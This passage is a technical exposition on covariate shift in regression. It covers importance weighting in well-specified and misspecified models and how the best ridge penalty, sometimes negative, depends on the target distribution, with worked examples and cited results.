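E_S[q(x) x(xᵀw − y)] = Σ_T(w − w*)

On average, one-pass SGD with importance weights therefore learns each direction at a speed set by the target variance, as if it were training on target data. But the weights make the gradients noisier, because label noise adds σ²E_T[q(x)xxᵀ] to their covariance instead of the σ²Σ_T it would add if SGD trained on target data. A few examples with very large weights can dominate this noise, and they also force SGD to take smaller steps.

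### When there are fewer weights than examples

Importance weighting dates from a time when models usually had fewer parameters than examples and could not fit them all. There it can help a lot if the model is wrong. Take y = x² again, fitted with a straight line, with source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and target inputs between 1 and 2. With plentiful data, plain least squares gives a slope of 2 and a mean squared error of 0.089 on the target. Importance weighting gives zero weight to inputs below 1, which results in a slope of 3 and an error of 0.0056.

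If the linear model is correct, this advantage disappears. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that in that case plain maximum likelihood on source data is minimax optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors, given enough examples. The proof does not require the density ratio to be bounded. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares, whose excess risk on the target grows with the ratios of target to source variance, as described earlier.

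Importance weighting can make the error much larger here. Suppose the only input is 3 for 90% of source examples and 1 for the rest, with the proportions reversed in the target. Plain least squares has an excess risk of about 0.22σ²/n on the target, while weighted least squares has about 4.6σ²/n, or 21 times as much. The examples with x = 3 are the most informative about the slope, because label noise is small relative to x there, but importance weighting gives each of them very little weight.

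The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not extend to models with more weights than examples. It requires Σ_S to have an inverse and n to exceed a threshold that grows with the number of weights. With fewer examples, shrinking the weights or using the optimal preconditioner can do much better than plain least squares.

Kernel regression falls between these cases because it effectively has infinitely many weights but usually doesn't fit the data exactly. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, analysed weighted versions of ridge, early-stopped gradient descent and related methods. Their models are misspecified in the sense that the true function would need a weight vector of infinite length, although functions with weight vectors of finite length can come arbitrarily close to it.

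If the density ratio is bounded, the eigenvalues of the kernel on the target fall as i⁻ᵃ, and the true function is smooth enough, the excess risk falls as n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), which is the best possible rate without a shift. Here r again measures how much of the signal lies in the head, but on the target, and values below 1/2 mean misspecification. For a = 2, r = 0.4 and a kernel with favourable properties, the rate is n^(−0.62). When the density ratio is unbounded, Liu and Guo cap the importance weights at a level that grows slowly with n. The resulting rate is arbitrarily close to the best one if the true function is smooth enough that its weight vector has finite norm, but the guaranteed rate is slower for misspecified problems.

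These results prove that importance weighting works in such models, but they do not prove that it is necessary. If no input is more than W times as common in the target as in the source, any model's excess risk on the target is at most W times its excess risk on the source. So if unweighted training learns the true function on the source, it also learns it on the target. Importance weighting helps the straight line fitted to x² so much more because a straight line cannot represent x², however much data there is.

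### The best ridge penalty for a target

A ridge penalty does change the result of training, but the best penalty depends on the target. Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2), the true weights are (1, 0) and there is no noise, so the label is 1. Ridge regression returns

(1, 2)/(5 + α)

so changing the penalty α only rescales the weights.

| Target inputs | Best penalty | Resulting weights | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty |
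|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in both directions | 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only the first input varies | −4 | (1, 2) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Only the second input varies | Infinite | (0, 0) | 0.16 | 0 |

The minimum-norm interpolator gives the first input too little weight and the second too much. If only the first input varies in the target data, scaling up both weights reduces the target error, because the growing error in the second weight doesn't add to it. The scaled model then predicts 5 on the training example, whose label is 1.

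Unlabelled target inputs are not enough to find this penalty, because it also depends on the true weights. True weights of (0, 0.5) would have given the same training label, but the best penalty for a target in which only the first input varies would then be infinite instead of −4.

Patil and colleagues proved general conditions for the sign of the best ridge penalty as the numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion. Suppose the source inputs vary equally in all directions, there are more weights than examples, and the labels have no noise. The best penalty is then negative if the target inputs vary more along w* than on average over all directions. Label noise makes this condition harder to meet, because a negative penalty amplifies the fitted noise. With fewer weights than examples, the best penalty under covariate shift is never negative.

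Model shift can make the best ridge penalty negative even then. Least squares on noiseless source data recovers the source's true weights. If the target's true weights are twice as large, a penalty of −λ/2 corrects the estimate in a direction with sample eigenvalue λ by doubling it.

Patil and colleagues also tried this on MNIST, using ridge regression to predict a digit's value. They removed digits from the test set but not the training set. The best penalty was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 with one removed, 0 with two and −0.48 with three. Removing digits changes the best linear fit as well as the inputs, so this is not a pure covariate shift.

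Tuning on source data is safe in the case already mentioned, where the true weights are random with no preferred direction. For ordinary ridge regression, the best penalty is then

α = dσ² / (n E‖w*‖²)

for every target covariance. With 1,000 weights, 100 examples, noise variance 0.1 and true weights of length 1, that is a penalty of 1. Cross-validation on the source, which chooses the penalty by testing on held-out source examples, then also finds the right penalty for the target. Patil and colleagues caution that such true weights are generally unrealistic.

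For random-feature regression, Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated how much the target error increases when the ridge penalty is tuned on the source distribution instead of the target. When there were fewer features than examples and the shift was hard, the best penalty for the target was much larger than the best for the source. With more features than examples, the two penalties were close. As features were added, the target error peaked when the penalty was tuned on the source, but not when it was tuned on the target.
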